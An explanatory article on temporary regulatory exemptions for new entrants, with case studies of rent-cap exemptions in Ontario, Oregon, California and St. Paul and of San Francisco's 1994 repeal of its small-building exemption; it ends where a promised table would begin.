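# Temporary regulatory exemptions for new entrants: who gains, who pays, and whether AI rules could use them

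## What temporary exemptions for new entrants are and why governments grant them

A temporary exemption releases some firms, products or buildings from all or part of a rule for a limited time. Governments often grant one to new entrants (firms, products or facilities that have recently entered a regulated market) so that they can become established before they bear the rule's full cost. Landlords of new apartment buildings, makers of generic medicines and small energy suppliers have all received broadly similar treatment, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write similar clauses into rules for artificial intelligence.

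In March 2011 Britain's coalition government announced an unusually broad exemption in *Government bins business red tape*. Businesses with fewer than ten employees and "genuine start ups" would be exempt from new domestic regulation for three years from 1 April 2011. Fallon (2013), then a business minister, told Parliament that the government based the exemption on evidence that new rules burden smaller businesses disproportionately, and on those businesses' importance for jobs and growth.

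### Four forms that are easy to confuse

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a country introduces a yearly safety inspection on 1 January 2030. Lawmakers could soften it in four ways.

| Form | Who escapes the inspection | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for newcomers | A firm that opens after 1 January 2030, for its first three years | New entrants over incumbents |
| Grandfathering | A firm already open on that date | Incumbents over new entrants |
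| Small-firm exemption | Any firm with fewer than ten employees, whatever its age | Small firms over large ones |
| Sunset clause on the inspection rule | Nobody until 1 January 2035, then everybody unless lawmakers renew the rule | No particular group |

Newcomer exemptions and grandfathering have opposite effects on competition. A newcomer exemption can let a young firm undercut an incumbent (a firm already in the market) because only the incumbent pays for inspections, whereas under grandfathering only the newcomer pays. The legal economist Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, defines grandfathering as "exempting pre-enactment investments from reforms" and notes that it can do more than spare existing firms a loss. If a government bans a product but applies the ban only to new manufacturers, the existing ones may end up better off than before because nobody new can compete with them.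 People probably confuse the two arrangements because both depend on a date, but they differ in whether the exemption covers firms from before or after it.

A small-firm exemption spares firms from a rule if they fall below a set number of customers, employees, revenue or computing power, whatever their age. It can cover a forty-year-old bakery with six staff and exclude a multinational's new subsidiary that opens with a thousand. Headcount can be a misleading measure of size, however. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) scrutinises British ministries' estimates of what new rules will cost. Its guidance for them, *Small and Micro Business Assessments* (2019), warns about businesses with few employees but a large turnover or market share.

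The British scheme began as three years of help for start-ups and very small firms, but became an open-ended policy for small businesses, whether or not they were new. In June 2013 Fallon announced that the government would assess each new rule and, by default, exempt small as well as very small businesses wherever most of the rule's benefit would survive. The RPC now defines these businesses as those with up to 49 full-time employees, so a small, long-established bakery qualifies but a start-up with sixty staff does not.

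Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, describes a sunset clause as a date on which a law ends unless the legislature acts to keep it. Lawmakers can attach one to a rule or to an exemption from the rule. If they take no further action, a sunset clause on the rule frees every firm from it, while one on the exemption brings the exempt firms under the rule.

### Five choices in every exemption

An exemption for new entrants must define who counts as new, because an owner can close a firm and open another days later with the same staff. Under the British rules that applied the 2011 exemption, a business generally did not count as new if its owner had run much the same business within the previous six months, or had taken over the activities from someone else by arrangement. A large company can also try to qualify by putting its work into a small subsidiary. An affiliation rule addresses this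 by counting a firm together with its owners and sister companies.

Governments must also decide when the exemption period starts. Britain's three years began on the same day for every firm, so a start-up founded in April 2011 got about three years of relief and one founded in January 2014 got three months at most. A rolling exemption, which lasts a set number of years from each firm's or product's own start, would give both the same relief, but it has no natural end because new firms keep qualifying. A cut-off date, the fixed calendar date that decides whether something is exempt, prevents later entrants from qualifying but can cause a rush to qualify in time. Kaplow points out that investors have a reason to hurry projects forward when a government delays a rule and also plans to exempt whatever exists on the day the rule takes effect.

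An exemption may end on a set date or after an event, such as the firm passing a certain revenue. The full cost of compliance can then fall on the firm all at once (a cliff) or rise gradually (a phase-in). Lawmakers can also extend an exemption or make it permanent. Gersen recounts that the 1994 US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent, while Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, in 2006. An expiry date is weak evidence that an exemption will end, particularly when the firms that benefit from it are organised enough to lobby.

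Most exemptions do not need to lift every duty. The British exemption did not extend to public safety or national security, according to XpertHR's *Government announces exemption from new regulation for small businesses*. It covered only new domestic rules, so firms still had to obey existing ones. The RPC lists alternatives to exemption, including extra time to comply, registration instead of a full licence, and warnings instead of penalties. It reserves temporary exemption for cases where immediate compliance would harm the business, for instance because a firm has to redesign its product.

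When an exempt firm stops performing a duty, the work may go undone, leaving the people it protected to bear the consequences. But if the government has fixed the total amount of work, the firms still under the rule must do more of it. This second outcome is one kind of cost shifting, the movement of a cost from exempt parties onto those still covered or onto the public. Britain's energy department, DECC, forecast in its *Consultation on raising the threshold* (2010) that exempting more small suppliers from energy-saving programmes would move £13.4 million of cost onto larger suppliers over five years. This would add 13 to 14 pence a year to the typical gas and electricity bill of the larger suppliers' customers. DECC considered the sum too small to matter. It was hard to disagree at that scale, but the forecast assumed only four small suppliers, and the shift grows with the exempt share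 of the market.

### The fixed-cost argument

The main argument for exempting young firms is that some compliance costs, such as those of reading the rule, setting up records and training staff, hardly vary with how much a firm sells. A hypothetical duty that costs every firm $500,000 a year would take 25% of revenue at a firm with sales of $2 million, but only 0.025% at a firm with sales of $2 billion. An entrepreneur who expects such a burden may never open a business, which leaves incumbents with less competition.

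When a British ministry proposed making energy suppliers print a machine-readable code on household bills, it found that ten small suppliers, with about 0.2% of the market between them, would bear 3.2% of the cost, around £120,000. The ministry exempted them, and nearly all households would still get the code. The RPC compares this with a proposal on badly run waste sites, where about 40% of the operators were small. Exempting them would have lost much of the benefit, so the ministry kept them in and let them use simpler management systems and cheaper qualifications. Both markets had the fixed-cost problem, but small firms accounted for a much larger share of the activity in the waste market.

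Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) reviewed the American studies and concluded that complying with many regulations costs small firms more relative to their size. The review includes an estimate by Crain and Hopkins for the US Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supports small firms. They put the cost of federal regulation in 2000 at $6,975 per employee in firms with fewer than twenty staff, 60% above the figure for larger firms. Brock and Evans, however, found no substantial disadvantage for small firms in controlling pollution. Bradford gives this result limited weight because many small firms were already exempt in law or in practice. A study that compares large firms under a full rule with small firms under a weaker one will tend to understate small firms' disadvantage.

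Firms can avoid some fixed compliance costs. Bradford mentions specialists who sell standard pension plans to small employers for less than it would cost each employer to design its own, since the specialist spreads the work over many clients. The case for an exemption is weaker where firms can buy ready-made compliance.

Bradford reports that the small firm's disadvantage appears to persist, rather than fade as firms get used to a rule. This is a problem for temporary exemptions, because a firm has to grow during the exemption to reduce its disadvantage. If the $2 million firm gets three years of relief and grows by 50% a year, it reaches $6.75 million, and the $500,000 duty then takes about 7% of revenue. If it grows by 10% a year, it reaches roughly $2.7 million, and the duty takes nearly 19%. The slow-growing firm has only postponed the burden, and it will have a strong case for a second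 exemption on the same grounds as the first.

Governments also grant exemptions for reasons other than fixed costs. DECC wanted small energy suppliers to put pressure on the prices of the six large ones. Lawmakers facing a new risk may want to experiment, and Gersen argues that temporary laws suit this well because they give lawmakers a set occasion to use new information. Some rules are also written around how incumbents do business. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that reviews national competition rules, describes a Greek law that barred online travel agencies without a physical office from selling package holidays. Greece removed the restriction permanently, which seems a better remedy than a temporary exemption when the rule itself is at fault.

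### What the percentages leave out

The duty's cost as a share of revenue, 25% at the $2 million firm and 0.025% at the $2 billion firm, does not measure the harm the duty prevents. Suppose the $500,000 duty prevents five cents of harm to customers for every dollar of a firm's revenue. It then prevents $100,000 of harm at the smaller firm, which is less than it costs, and $100 million at the larger one. Under Bradford's formula for this comparison, an exemption is efficient for any firm smaller than F ÷ (b − a), where F is the fixed cost of compliance, a is the additional cost per unit of size, and b is the benefit per unit of size. In the example, a is zero and b is 0.05, so the break-even point is $10 million of revenue.

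The result depends on b, which may be higher for small firms. Richard Pierce, a law professor whose argument Bradford discusses, holds that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. If the $2 million firm causes fifty cents of harm per dollar of sales, exempting it saves $500,000 but allows $1 million of harm. Bradford replies that there is still some break-even size, because the harm a firm can do shrinks towards zero with its size, while the fixed cost stays the same. That is correct, but a threshold set at the wrong size can still do more harm than good. Bradford also concedes that the case for exemptions becomes more ambiguous once the costs of running them are included.

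A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats the number and size of firms as fixed. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) models firms that enter, leave and change their output in response to the rule, including some that shrink to qualify for the exemption. Harmful work moves towards the exempt firms. In this model, higher compliance costs need not justify a larger exemption, and the best exemption may be none, however expensive compliance is. This is because a firm that is undecided between complying and shrinking earns the same profit either way. That profit already accounts for its compliance costs, so for society the two choices differ only in the harm they cause.

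Some of the effects predicted by models have occurred in practice. Kaplow cites American research suggesting that production moved to new, small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. Fines and lawsuits may not make up for weaker oversight, since a small firm often has too little money to pay for the damage it causes and less of a reputation to lose. The RPC tells ministries that exemption can backfire where a rule protects public safety or consumers, or where business would shift to the exempt firms.

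Even when an exemption's benefits exceed its harms, the benefits and harms fall on different people. In the first version of the example, customers bear the $100,000 of harm, while the firm keeps $500,000 unless competition forces it to pass some on in lower prices.

### Who gains and who pays

Economists call this a distributional effect, meaning a change in who gains and who loses rather than in the total. Exempt firms clearly gain because they save the cost of complying and may also take sales from others. Covered rivals, the firms still under the rule, lose any sales the exempt firms take and may have to take on extra obligations. Customers, or tenants where the product is housing, gain if new firms lower prices or add to supply, and lose if covered firms pass extra costs on to them. Taxpayers bear a cost when the state makes up lost revenue or pays for compliance. The exemption can also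 affect people exposed to the harm the rule was supposed to prevent, who may be customers, employees, or neighbours who never bought anything from the exempt firm.

These groups overlap. A tenant may live in a flat that was built only because of the exemption and still pay a rent increase that the rule would have forbidden. An exemption also doesn't cause every change that follows it. Bradford notes that studies tracking the number and size of firms after a new rule cannot easily separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry.

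Lawmakers intend some of a policy's distributional effects but not others. In Kaplow's example, a tax rise on the rich is supposed to leave them with less, so compensating them would make no sense. A health reform may also cost people who own shares in health companies, but hurting them is unlikely to be its purpose, and a government could compensate them without undoing the reform. By that test, DECC intended the small energy suppliers to become more competitive with the large ones. It foresaw and accepted the extra pence on other households' bills, but they were not its aim. A household that complained about its bill would therefore have had a better claim than a large supplier that complained of losing its advantage. The supplier would have been objecting to the policy itself, whereas DECC could have funded the same relief without adding to household bills.

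## New rental buildings exempt from rent caps in Ontario, Oregon, California and St. Paul

A rent cap limits how much a landlord can raise the rent each year. Most governments that adopt one exempt new buildings, because a developer who expects low rents can decide not to build. Owners of existing buildings have fewer ways to avoid a cap, but they can rent out less housing. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) found that landlords cut their supply of rental housing by 15% after San Francisco extended its cap to their buildings in the 1990s.

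The earliest rent caps in North America froze rents outright. *Study of the Impacts of Rent Control Policies* (2020), which KPMG carried out for Canada's federal housing agency, CMHC, describes how landlords under a freeze moved their money into other investments and stopped maintaining the buildings they kept. From the 1970s, governments adopted looser caps and exempted newly built units so that investors would keep building. KPMG adds that an exemption should ideally last long enough for investors to disregard the cap that follows. Quebec exempts new buildings for five years, while Manitoba lengthened its exemption in 2001 from five years to between fifteen and twenty.

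### Fixed dates and fifteen-year periods

| Place | Exempt units | End of the exemption | Yearly cap on other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | First occupied after 15 November 2018 | None set | 1.9% in 2027 |
| Oregon | Less than 15 years old | After 15 years | 7% plus inflation, as passed in 2019 |
| California (state cap) | Less than 15 years old | After 15 years | 5% plus inflation, at most 10% |
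| St. Paul, Minnesota | First certificate of occupancy after 31 December 2004 | None set | 3%, with exceptions |

Ontario exempts flats from its rent cap if their first tenant moved in after 15 November 2018. As the law stands, the exemption is permanent, and flats occupied earlier stay under the cap. The exemption also covers additions to existing buildings and some new basement flats, according to Tribunals Ontario's *Rent control changes to the Residential Tenancies Act* (2019). Landlords of exempt units can raise the rent by any amount, but only once a year and with 90 days' notice.

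Oregon and California have rolling exemptions, which last fifteen years from the date of each building's certificate of occupancy, the document that allows people to move in. The difference between a rolling exemption and a fixed cut-off date grows over time. If a city starts with 100,000 rental units, adds 1,000 a year and loses none, then after forty years a cut-off date at the start would exempt 40,000 of its 140,000 units, or 29%. A fifteen-year rolling exemption would cover 15,000, or 11%, and that share would keep shrinking.

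California also has a cut-off date. The Costa-Hawkins Act, a state law from 1995, stops cities from capping rents in buildings finished since then. The state's own, looser cap came later and applies to buildings once they are fifteen years old. San Francisco limits increases in many older buildings to 60% of inflation. With inflation at 3%, a tenant in one of those buildings would face an increase of at most 1.8% in a year, while a tenant in a building from 2005 could face 8% under the state cap. So when a building's rolling exemption ends, it comes under a much looser cap than many older buildings nearby. Legislators passed the state cap in 2019 and set it to expire on 1 January 2030, just as buildings from 2015 would turn fifteen.

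### What the end of an exemption costs an investor

Investors value a rental building by adding up the rents they expect, discounting later rents more heavily. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar due in fifteen years is worth about 36 cents today. A building that earns $1 million a year after costs, forever and without growth, is worth $1 million ÷ 0.07, or $14.3 million. The rents after year 15 are the same stream starting fifteen years later, so they make up 36% of that value (1 ÷ 1.07¹⁵), or $5.2 million. The rents after year 20 make up 26%, or $3.7 million.

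The landlord still collects rent from year 16 on, so the cap removes only part of that 36%. If the cap held rents 10% below the market level from then on, the building would lose a tenth of the 36%, or less than 4% of its value.

The level-rent calculation ignores rising rents, the reason people want a cap. Suppose instead that market rents grow by 3% a year, the cap allows 2%, and the landlord can never reset the rent between tenants. A cap from the first day would reduce the building's value by 20%. A fifteen-year exemption would cut that loss to about 12%, and a twenty-year exemption to about 10%. Ontario and California let landlords return to the market rent when a tenant leaves, so the loss there would be smaller.

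These figures also show which projects depend on an exemption. If a building would be worth $100 million without any cap, it is worth $80 million with a cap from the start and $88 million with a fifteen-year exemption. A developer who can build it for $75 million will go ahead with or without the exemption, and one whose costs are $95 million will not build in either case. The exemption changes the decision only for a developer whose costs are between $80 million and $88 million.

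This assumes that investors expect the exemption to last fifteen years. If they expect lawmakers to withdraw it after five, the loss rises to about 17%, most of the way back to the loss with no exemption.

### Ontario withdraws an exemption and grants another

According to CMHC, Ontario began exempting newly built units from its rent cap in 1992. The exemption had no end date and lasted until April 2017, when the province extended the cap to those buildings as well as to future ones. An owner who opened a building in 2015 expecting a permanent exemption had it for only two years. Nineteen months after the repeal, a new government announced that it would exempt new units again to encourage construction, and that it would keep its promise to preserve rent control for existing tenants (Government of Ontario, 2018).

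The promise to tenants ruled out a full return to the old rules. Buildings from between 1992 and November 2018 stayed under the cap, so investors who had relied on the first exemption did not get it back, and only later investors benefited from the second. This was fair to tenants who had just gained protection. But a developer deciding whether to build in 2019 could see that the first exemption, like the second, had no expiry date, and that lawmakers had ended it for buildings that were already standing.

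KPMG lists Ontario's long exemptions as a strength of its system and its frequent policy changes as a weakness, because uncertainty can reduce the supply and value of rental housing. Its literature review cites reports that Toronto developers responded to the 2017 law by putting money meant for rental buildings into condominiums. It is hard to know how much of this shift came from lost trust, because Toronto's house prices had climbed dramatically, which made condominiums attractive anyway. The repeal also capped the rents of new buildings at the same time as it showed that the province would break this kind of promise, and the cap alone gave developers a reason to build fewer rentals.

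### Construction and rents under the exemption

KPMG tried to measure the exemption's effect by comparing ten Canadian metropolitan areas, five with rent caps and five without. CMHC, which paid for the study, also lends money to developers of rental housing. The rent data covered 1981 to 2018, and the construction data started in 1988. KPMG adjusted for differences in factors including population, incomes, mortgage rates and building costs.

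Rents were about 3% higher where new units were exempt. KPMG thinks the most likely reason is that more units are outside the cap, which raises the average. If so, the difference reflects the mix of units and doesn't show that tenants in flats covered by the cap paid more.

KPMG estimated about 22% more rental starts per head with an exemption, but the result was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from roughly a quarter fewer starts to twice as many, so the exemption could have increased construction greatly or not at all. Ontario had an exemption in all but about one year after 1992, so KPMG had few changes to study. Evidence from individual cities is also inconclusive. Construction surged in Winnipeg while Manitoba exempted new units, as the theory predicts, but Toronto built the most in a period when landlords could not reset rents between tenants.

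*How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019* (Hyra, Schwegman and Alvarez Campbell) compared 373 California cities with and without local caps. It found no consistent relationship between the strictness of a city's cap and the number of rental units the city added. The share of households that moved was about five percentage points lower in cities with caps. On two of the study's three measures, stricter caps were also associated with slightly higher median rents.

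Costa-Hawkins had already exempted new buildings in all of these cities, so developers faced no local cap on what they built, however strict the cap on older buildings was. The construction result from Hyra and colleagues is therefore not good evidence that rent caps do no harm to building. It could mean that the exemption protected construction, or that caps never mattered much to developers. Hyra and colleagues suggest that local limits on land use may matter more to them. A better test needs a place that capped rents in new buildings too.

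### St. Paul caps every building, then changes its mind

Voters in St. Paul, Minnesota, approved a 3% cap on rent increases by 53% to 47% on 2 November 2021. The cap covered new buildings and still applied when a new tenant moved in. It took effect in May 2022. By then the city had softened it by letting landlords self-certify that they needed increases of up to 8%.

In September 2022 the council voted 5–2 for further changes, according to MPR News' *St. Paul City Council approves changes to rent control ordinance* (2022). From January 2023, one of these changes exempted buildings, including those already standing, for their first twenty years. In May 2025 the council voted 4–3 to replace this rolling exemption with a cut-off date. Under the City of Saint Paul's *Rent Stabilization Rules Update* (2025), a building is exempt if its first certificate of occupancy came after 31 December 2004.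 The exemption also covers offices and other premises that owners turned into housing after that date. Buildings from 2005 were reaching the end of their twenty years, but the new rule exempts them permanently.

Hembre, Starling and Xu (2026), in *Housing policies in Saint Paul yield mixed results, data and developers say*, published Census Bureau counts of the housing units that the city permitted each year. Set beside the rules, they look like this:

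| Year | Units permitted | Rule for new rental buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 2,000 | No cap |
| 2021 | More than 2,000 | No cap; vote in November |
| 2022 | 1,169 | Cap from May |
| 2023 | 1,204 | Exempt for 20 years |
| 2024 | 404 | Exempt for 20 years |
| 2025 | 357 | Exempt without limit from June |

The best evidence that capping new buildings deterred developers is the fall in permits in 2022, which was more than 40% in the first year after the vote. The market-rate share of new rental housing also fell from over four-fifths to under half, which is consistent with developers worrying about the cap. GlobeSt's *Twin Cities Rent Control Experiment Delivers Uneven Results* (2025) reported that permits in neighbouring Minneapolis, which has no cap, rose by nearly 300% over the same period. However, it put St. Paul's fall at 79%, far more than the Census unit counts show, so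 its Minneapolis figure may also be unreliable. Hembre and colleagues, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, say they have no hard data on what caused the drop in market-rate building. Even with the fall, 2022 was one of St. Paul's ten busiest years for building in five decades.

The much steeper fall in 2024 is harder to attribute to the cap. New buildings had been exempt for a year by then, and Axios' *St. Paul won't change rent control ordinance this year* (2024) noted that construction was slowing at a similar rate in Minneapolis. By the following spring, according to Axios' *St. Paul's rent control policy faces another rollback* (2025), construction was 90% below its pre-pandemic peak in Minneapolis and 80% below its 2020 level in St. Paul. Interest rates and building costs had risen in both cities. A simple before-and-after comparison makes the whole decline look like an effect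 of the cap. CBS News (2025), for example, compared an average of 1,014 new units a year from 2012 to 2022 with roughly 500 since 2023, but the exemption began in 2023.

St. Paul's twenty-year exemption coincided with a flat year for construction and then a collapse, so any benefit was too small to see against the wider slump. Several owners and developers told Hembre and colleagues that investors had stayed wary of the city since the vote. One said an out-of-town investor had asked whether a building in a suburb was under rent control. Owners and developers have an interest in looser rules, but their account is plausible because a city that has once capped rents in new buildings might do so again, and only a long record of leaving them uncapped would reassure investors.

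One good piece of local evidence for the permanent exemption comes from Highland Bridge, a 135-acre redevelopment of an old Ford plant. Developers suspended a large market-rate apartment project there after the 2021 vote, which also delayed affordable housing on the site that depended on the project's tax revenue. Building has restarted there since the 2025 amendment. Citywide permits fell again in 2025, although the new rule applied for only half the year.

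### Winners and losers from the original cap

Ahern and Giacoletti (2024), in *The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control*, estimated that St. Paul's cap lowered property values by 4.4% to 5.8% relative to the surrounding area. Rental properties lost a further 7% to 8% compared with similar owner-occupied homes, and apartment buildings with eight or more units lost over 13%. The study used nearly 170,000 sales between January 2018 and July 2022. It left out Minneapolis because voters there decided on policing and mayoral power on the same day St. Paul voted on the cap.

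Ahern and Giacoletti assume that tenants gain whatever their landlord loses. On that assumption, renters with incomes below $22,500 gained $2,667 on average, while those with incomes above $90,000 gained $15,563. They infer that rents in richer areas would have risen faster without the 3% limit, so the limit saved tenants there more. Small and large landlords lost similar shares of their property's value, 4.1% and 4.6%. Homeowners, who neither pay nor collect rent, bore the largest part of the total loss. An earlier version, *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul?* (Ahern and Giacoletti, 2022), reported that owners with lower incomes had lost the most, and people who cite the study may still have that version in mind. Ahern discloses owning rent-controlled property in California, and Giacoletti discloses being a tenant.

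The sales data end before the council created the exemption, so they reflect the cap without it. Hembre and colleagues note that new and newly renovated apartments attract high-income renters, the group with the largest estimated gains from the cap. Exempting newer buildings therefore probably took more from better-off tenants than from poor ones, though not all twenty-year-old buildings are luxury housing.

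Homeowners may also have paid through their taxes. As apartment buildings lost value, the property tax from them fell from $141 million in 2022 to $103 million in 2025, after inflation, and homeowners now pay a larger share of the total. Hembre and colleagues attribute the decline to rising operating costs as well as limits on rent. The tax burden shifted to homeowners from the capped buildings. New exempt buildings should reduce that shift because they add to the tax base.

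### Tenants without a ceiling

Tenants in exempt buildings face the most obvious risk. Ontario landlords can raise rents in covered units by 1.9% in 2027, down from 2.1% in 2026, according to Windsor News' *Renting?* (2026), and most need a tribunal's approval to go higher. On a rent of $2,000 a month, 1.9% is an increase of $38 a month. A landlord in an exempt building from 2019 could ask for $500 more a month. The tenant could refuse and leave, which may be what the landlord wants. The exemption therefore also weakens protection against eviction, because a large enough rent increase can force a tenant out.

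In *St. Paul's Rent Stabilization Works Quietly. The Exceptions, Less So*, Hanson (2026), a St. Paul renter, describes a 10% rent increase this year in a building that opened in 2022. Under the cap that voters approved, the landlord would have needed the city's permission, and tenants could have appealed. Newer buildings are now exempt, so neither protection applies, and Hanson is moving to an older building.

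Tenants in older buildings have less protection than a 3% cap suggests. By Hanson's count, landlords made 844 requests to exceed 3% in the first fourteen months, and the city approved 721. Tenants have appealed fewer than fifty times since 2022. Of the appeals the city decided, tenants at least partly won 13 and lost 17.

St. Paul's landlords must now warn prospective tenants if a unit is exempt from the rent cap, which helps people choosing between an old flat and a new one. The requirement came too late for anyone who moved into a ten-year-old building in the summer of 2022, when the cap applied to it, and lost that protection in January 2023.

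Tenants also risk a rent increase just before a rolling exemption ends, because the last uncapped rent becomes the base for every capped increase afterwards. A landlord might ordinarily let a reliable tenant keep paying $1,800 for a flat that would fetch $2,100, but has an incentive to close the gap in year 14. That incentive is weak under caps as loose as Oregon's and California's, since the landlord could catch up within a few years anyway. It would be stronger under St. Paul's 3% cap. Tenants who stay after the exemption ends gain a limit on later increases, which nobody in an exempt Ontario or St. Paul building can now expect.

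### The dispute between tenant groups and builders

Fair Rent Ontario is campaigning, under the title *Stable Homes. Secure Futures*, for the province to scrap the 2018 exemption and the right to reset rents between tenants. It argues that the gaps in the cap let landlords profit by pushing people out. In St. Paul, Tram Hoang, who managed the 2021 campaign for the cap, told Axios that better enforcement and strategy from city leaders could have avoided some of the trouble. Defenders of the cap can also point out that exempt market-rate flats do little for the poorest renters. According to one statement that Saint Paul City Council published when it reopened the question, weakening the cap would not produce the "deeply affordable" homes the city lacked.

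Builders reply that a rent cap protects no tenants in homes that never get built. In an account relayed by GlobeSt, the developer Ari Parritz said that after the vote, "People put their pencils down and left." The National Apartment Association (2022), which represents the apartment industry, welcomed the twenty-year exemption and said that housing starts had fallen 30% below their four-year average since the vote.

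The evidence from 2022 favors the builders' argument, but the later slump supports it only weakly because Minneapolis had one too. Council member Jost, who led the 2025 amendment, had originally wanted to keep renters in their homes and accepted that the cap was not the only cause of the slump. Jost changed the rule because the council could control the ordinance but not construction costs or interest rates, as quoted in Twin Cities Business' *St. Paul’s Rent Control Relaxed In Response to Development Downturn*.

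Tenants and investors may be closer than the choice between a 3% limit and no limit suggests. The main risk to tenants in new buildings is a sudden, very large rent increase, while investors mainly need rents to keep up with the market over many years. A high limit from the first day, at the level Oregon sets for older buildings, would prevent the $500 increase in the Ontario example. It would cost an investor who expects rents to grow by 3% a year almost nothing, as long as the investor trusted lawmakers not to lower it later.

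## San Francisco's withdrawal of the exemption for small rental buildings

San Francisco's first rent cap, in 1979, exempted new buildings, as most caps do. It also exempted buildings with up to four flats if the owner lived in one of them. Supporters of the second exemption saw these owners as modest local landlords, less driven by profit than large companies and more like their own tenants. In November 1994 voters ended the exemption for small buildings but kept the one for newer buildings, so a duplex built in 1975 came under the cap but one built in 1985 on the same street did not. Diamond and colleagues used this difference to study what happens when landlords lose an exemption.

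### How small landlords lost their exemption

According to *San Francisco Election Update (Archives)*, an owner qualified by living in the building for six consecutive months. Shaw, in *Tenant Politics*, describes how investors bought small buildings and moved in a relative or a co-owner with a 25% share, which exempted the other flats from the cap. Both a retired couple and an investment group with one resident partner could qualify. Opponents of the 1994 measure, Proposition I, replied that such abuse was rare and that the city could outlaw it without ending the exemption for everyone.

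The measure passed narrowly. Shaw, a tenant advocate, notes that landlords raised only $80,000 to fight it, compared with $300,000 to fight a tenants' proposal in 1992. Owners of large buildings were already under the cap, and some thought they would benefit if small landlords, who attracted more sympathy, were under it too. The exemption had left small landlords with few allies in the industry.

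The new rule took effect on 22 December 1994 with no phase-in. According to the San Francisco Rent Board, it returned rents in the newly covered flats to their 1 May level, so owners gained nothing by raising rents just before the vote. Owners who had not raised the rent for at least three years could apply for an extra increase of between 7.2% and 15.2%. Without this, landlords who had kept rents lowest would have lost the most. From then on, the city limited rent increases in these flats to its usual 60% of inflation.

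### Comparing buildings on either side of 1980

A simple comparison of tenants in capped and uncapped flats would be misleading, because people who plan to stay for a long time have more reason to look for a capped flat. But tenants who chose a small building before 1994 are very unlikely to have picked one built in 1975 over one built in 1985 to get a cap that voters had not yet approved. The construction date therefore divided these tenants almost at random, which is why economists call this a natural experiment.

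Diamond and colleagues studied tenants aged 20 to 65 who lived in buildings with two to four flats on 31 December 1993. Of these, 44,502 lived in buildings constructed between 1900 and 1979, which the 1994 measure covered. The comparison group was 1,861 tenants in buildings constructed between 1980 and 1990.

The researchers could follow tenants anywhere in the United States until 2016 using address histories from the data company Infutor, compiled from sources such as phone books, voter files and magazine subscriptions. Property records gave each building's age and its owners' names, and the researchers counted any resident who shared an owner's surname as an owner. City records showed which owners had renovated their buildings or turned them into condominiums, which are flats sold individually.

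The basic calculation was:

Effect of the cap = change in the covered group − change in the comparison group

The researchers compared the two groups within each zip code and among tenants who had moved in during the same year, so a boom in one neighbourhood would affect both groups alike and long tenancies in old buildings would not distort the result. Before 1994 the two groups had moved at similar rates. The effects on tenants were slightly larger when the researchers limited the covered group to buildings from 1960 to 1979, which most resemble those from the 1980s.

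The study's covered group includes every small building of the right age, but the old exemption applied only where an owner lived on site. Some of these tenants probably had the cap already. If so, the study understates the effect on tenants who gained it in 1994.

### More tenants stayed, but fewer homes were for rent

Between 2000 and 2004, 18.3% of the comparison group still lived at their 1993 address. The cap raised that share by 3.5 percentage points, or 19%, so the often-quoted "nearly 20%" means three or four more tenants in every hundred. The relative increase was smaller in the late 1990s (4%) and after 2005 (13%). Covered tenants were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to live in San Francisco in 2000–2004, which suggests that most of those who stayed at their address because of the cap would otherwise have left the city.

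The number of renters in the affected buildings also fell. By the late 2000s, the cap had reduced it by an estimated 14.5% of its early-1990s level. The 15% loss of rental supply is this figure rounded, though it counts people rather than flats. The estimate is imprecise because the comparison group contained only 892 buildings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 29%.

The evidence on conversions is much stronger. Covered buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or tenancies in common. The margin of error is about one point either way. In a tenancy in common, residents own the building jointly and each occupy a flat.

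Conversion was attractive because the Costa-Hawkins Act bars cities from capping rents in condominiums as well as in new buildings, as Ballotpedia's *California Local Rent Control Initiative (2018)* explains. The exemption for new buildings was meant to encourage construction, but it also gave landlords a reason to demolish old flats covered by the cap and put up exempt buildings. Redeveloped buildings outside the cap replaced about 7% of the affected rental housing.

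Owners first had to empty the building. They could move in themselves, pay tenants to leave, or use the Ellis Act, a state law that allows evictions when an owner stops renting out a property.

### Where the 5.1% rent increase comes from

In a 2018 version of the study, Diamond and colleagues used a model to estimate the effect on rents across the city, because the natural experiment cannot measure it. If landlords withdraw flats and rents rise everywhere, tenants in both groups face the same higher rents when they move, so comparing the two groups does not reveal the increase.

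The researchers began with the 15% loss of renters in small buildings, which they said held 44% of the relevant housing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 6% of the city's rental supply. In their model, households decide each year whether to stay, move within San Francisco, or leave, weighing rent against moving costs and their attachment to the neighbourhood. The researchers estimated these preferences from tenants' actual moves. They then cut the supply by 6% in every San Francisco zip code and calculated that rents would have to rise by 5.1% for that share of residents to live elsewhere.

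The 44% figure is uncertain. The 2018 version describes it once as a share of all rental housing and once as a share of the housing not yet under rent control. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, put the affected buildings at 30% of the city's rental stock. Rents in the model rise in proportion to the lost supply, so using 30% would lower the estimated rent increase to about 3.5%.

The model also treats a converted flat as lost housing, although its buyer may have moved out of a rented flat nearby. The number of owners living in the affected buildings rose by 8.1% of the buildings' earlier population. If all these additional owners would otherwise have rented in San Francisco, the net loss of housing would be less than half as large, and the rent increase would be a little over 2%. The calculation could also understate the rent increase, because it leaves out any extra demand from richer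 people drawn to the converted homes.

The estimated rent increase has changed between versions. *Rent Control Works* (Preston and Singh, 2018) reports that a draft from October 2017 gave 7%. The 2019 version gives no figure, only the statement that rents probably rose, but the 5.1% reappears in the slides *Rent Control Effects* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2020). It is reasonable to believe that withdrawing flats raised rents, but the size of the increase is a rough guess. It was small compared with the rent rises during the technology boom of the time. Shaw reports that rents in the city climbed 37% in the year to February 1997.

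### Which tenants gained

The cap's effect on sitting tenants varied with their age, how long they had lived in the flat, and how fast local house prices were rising. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in their chance of staying at the same address.

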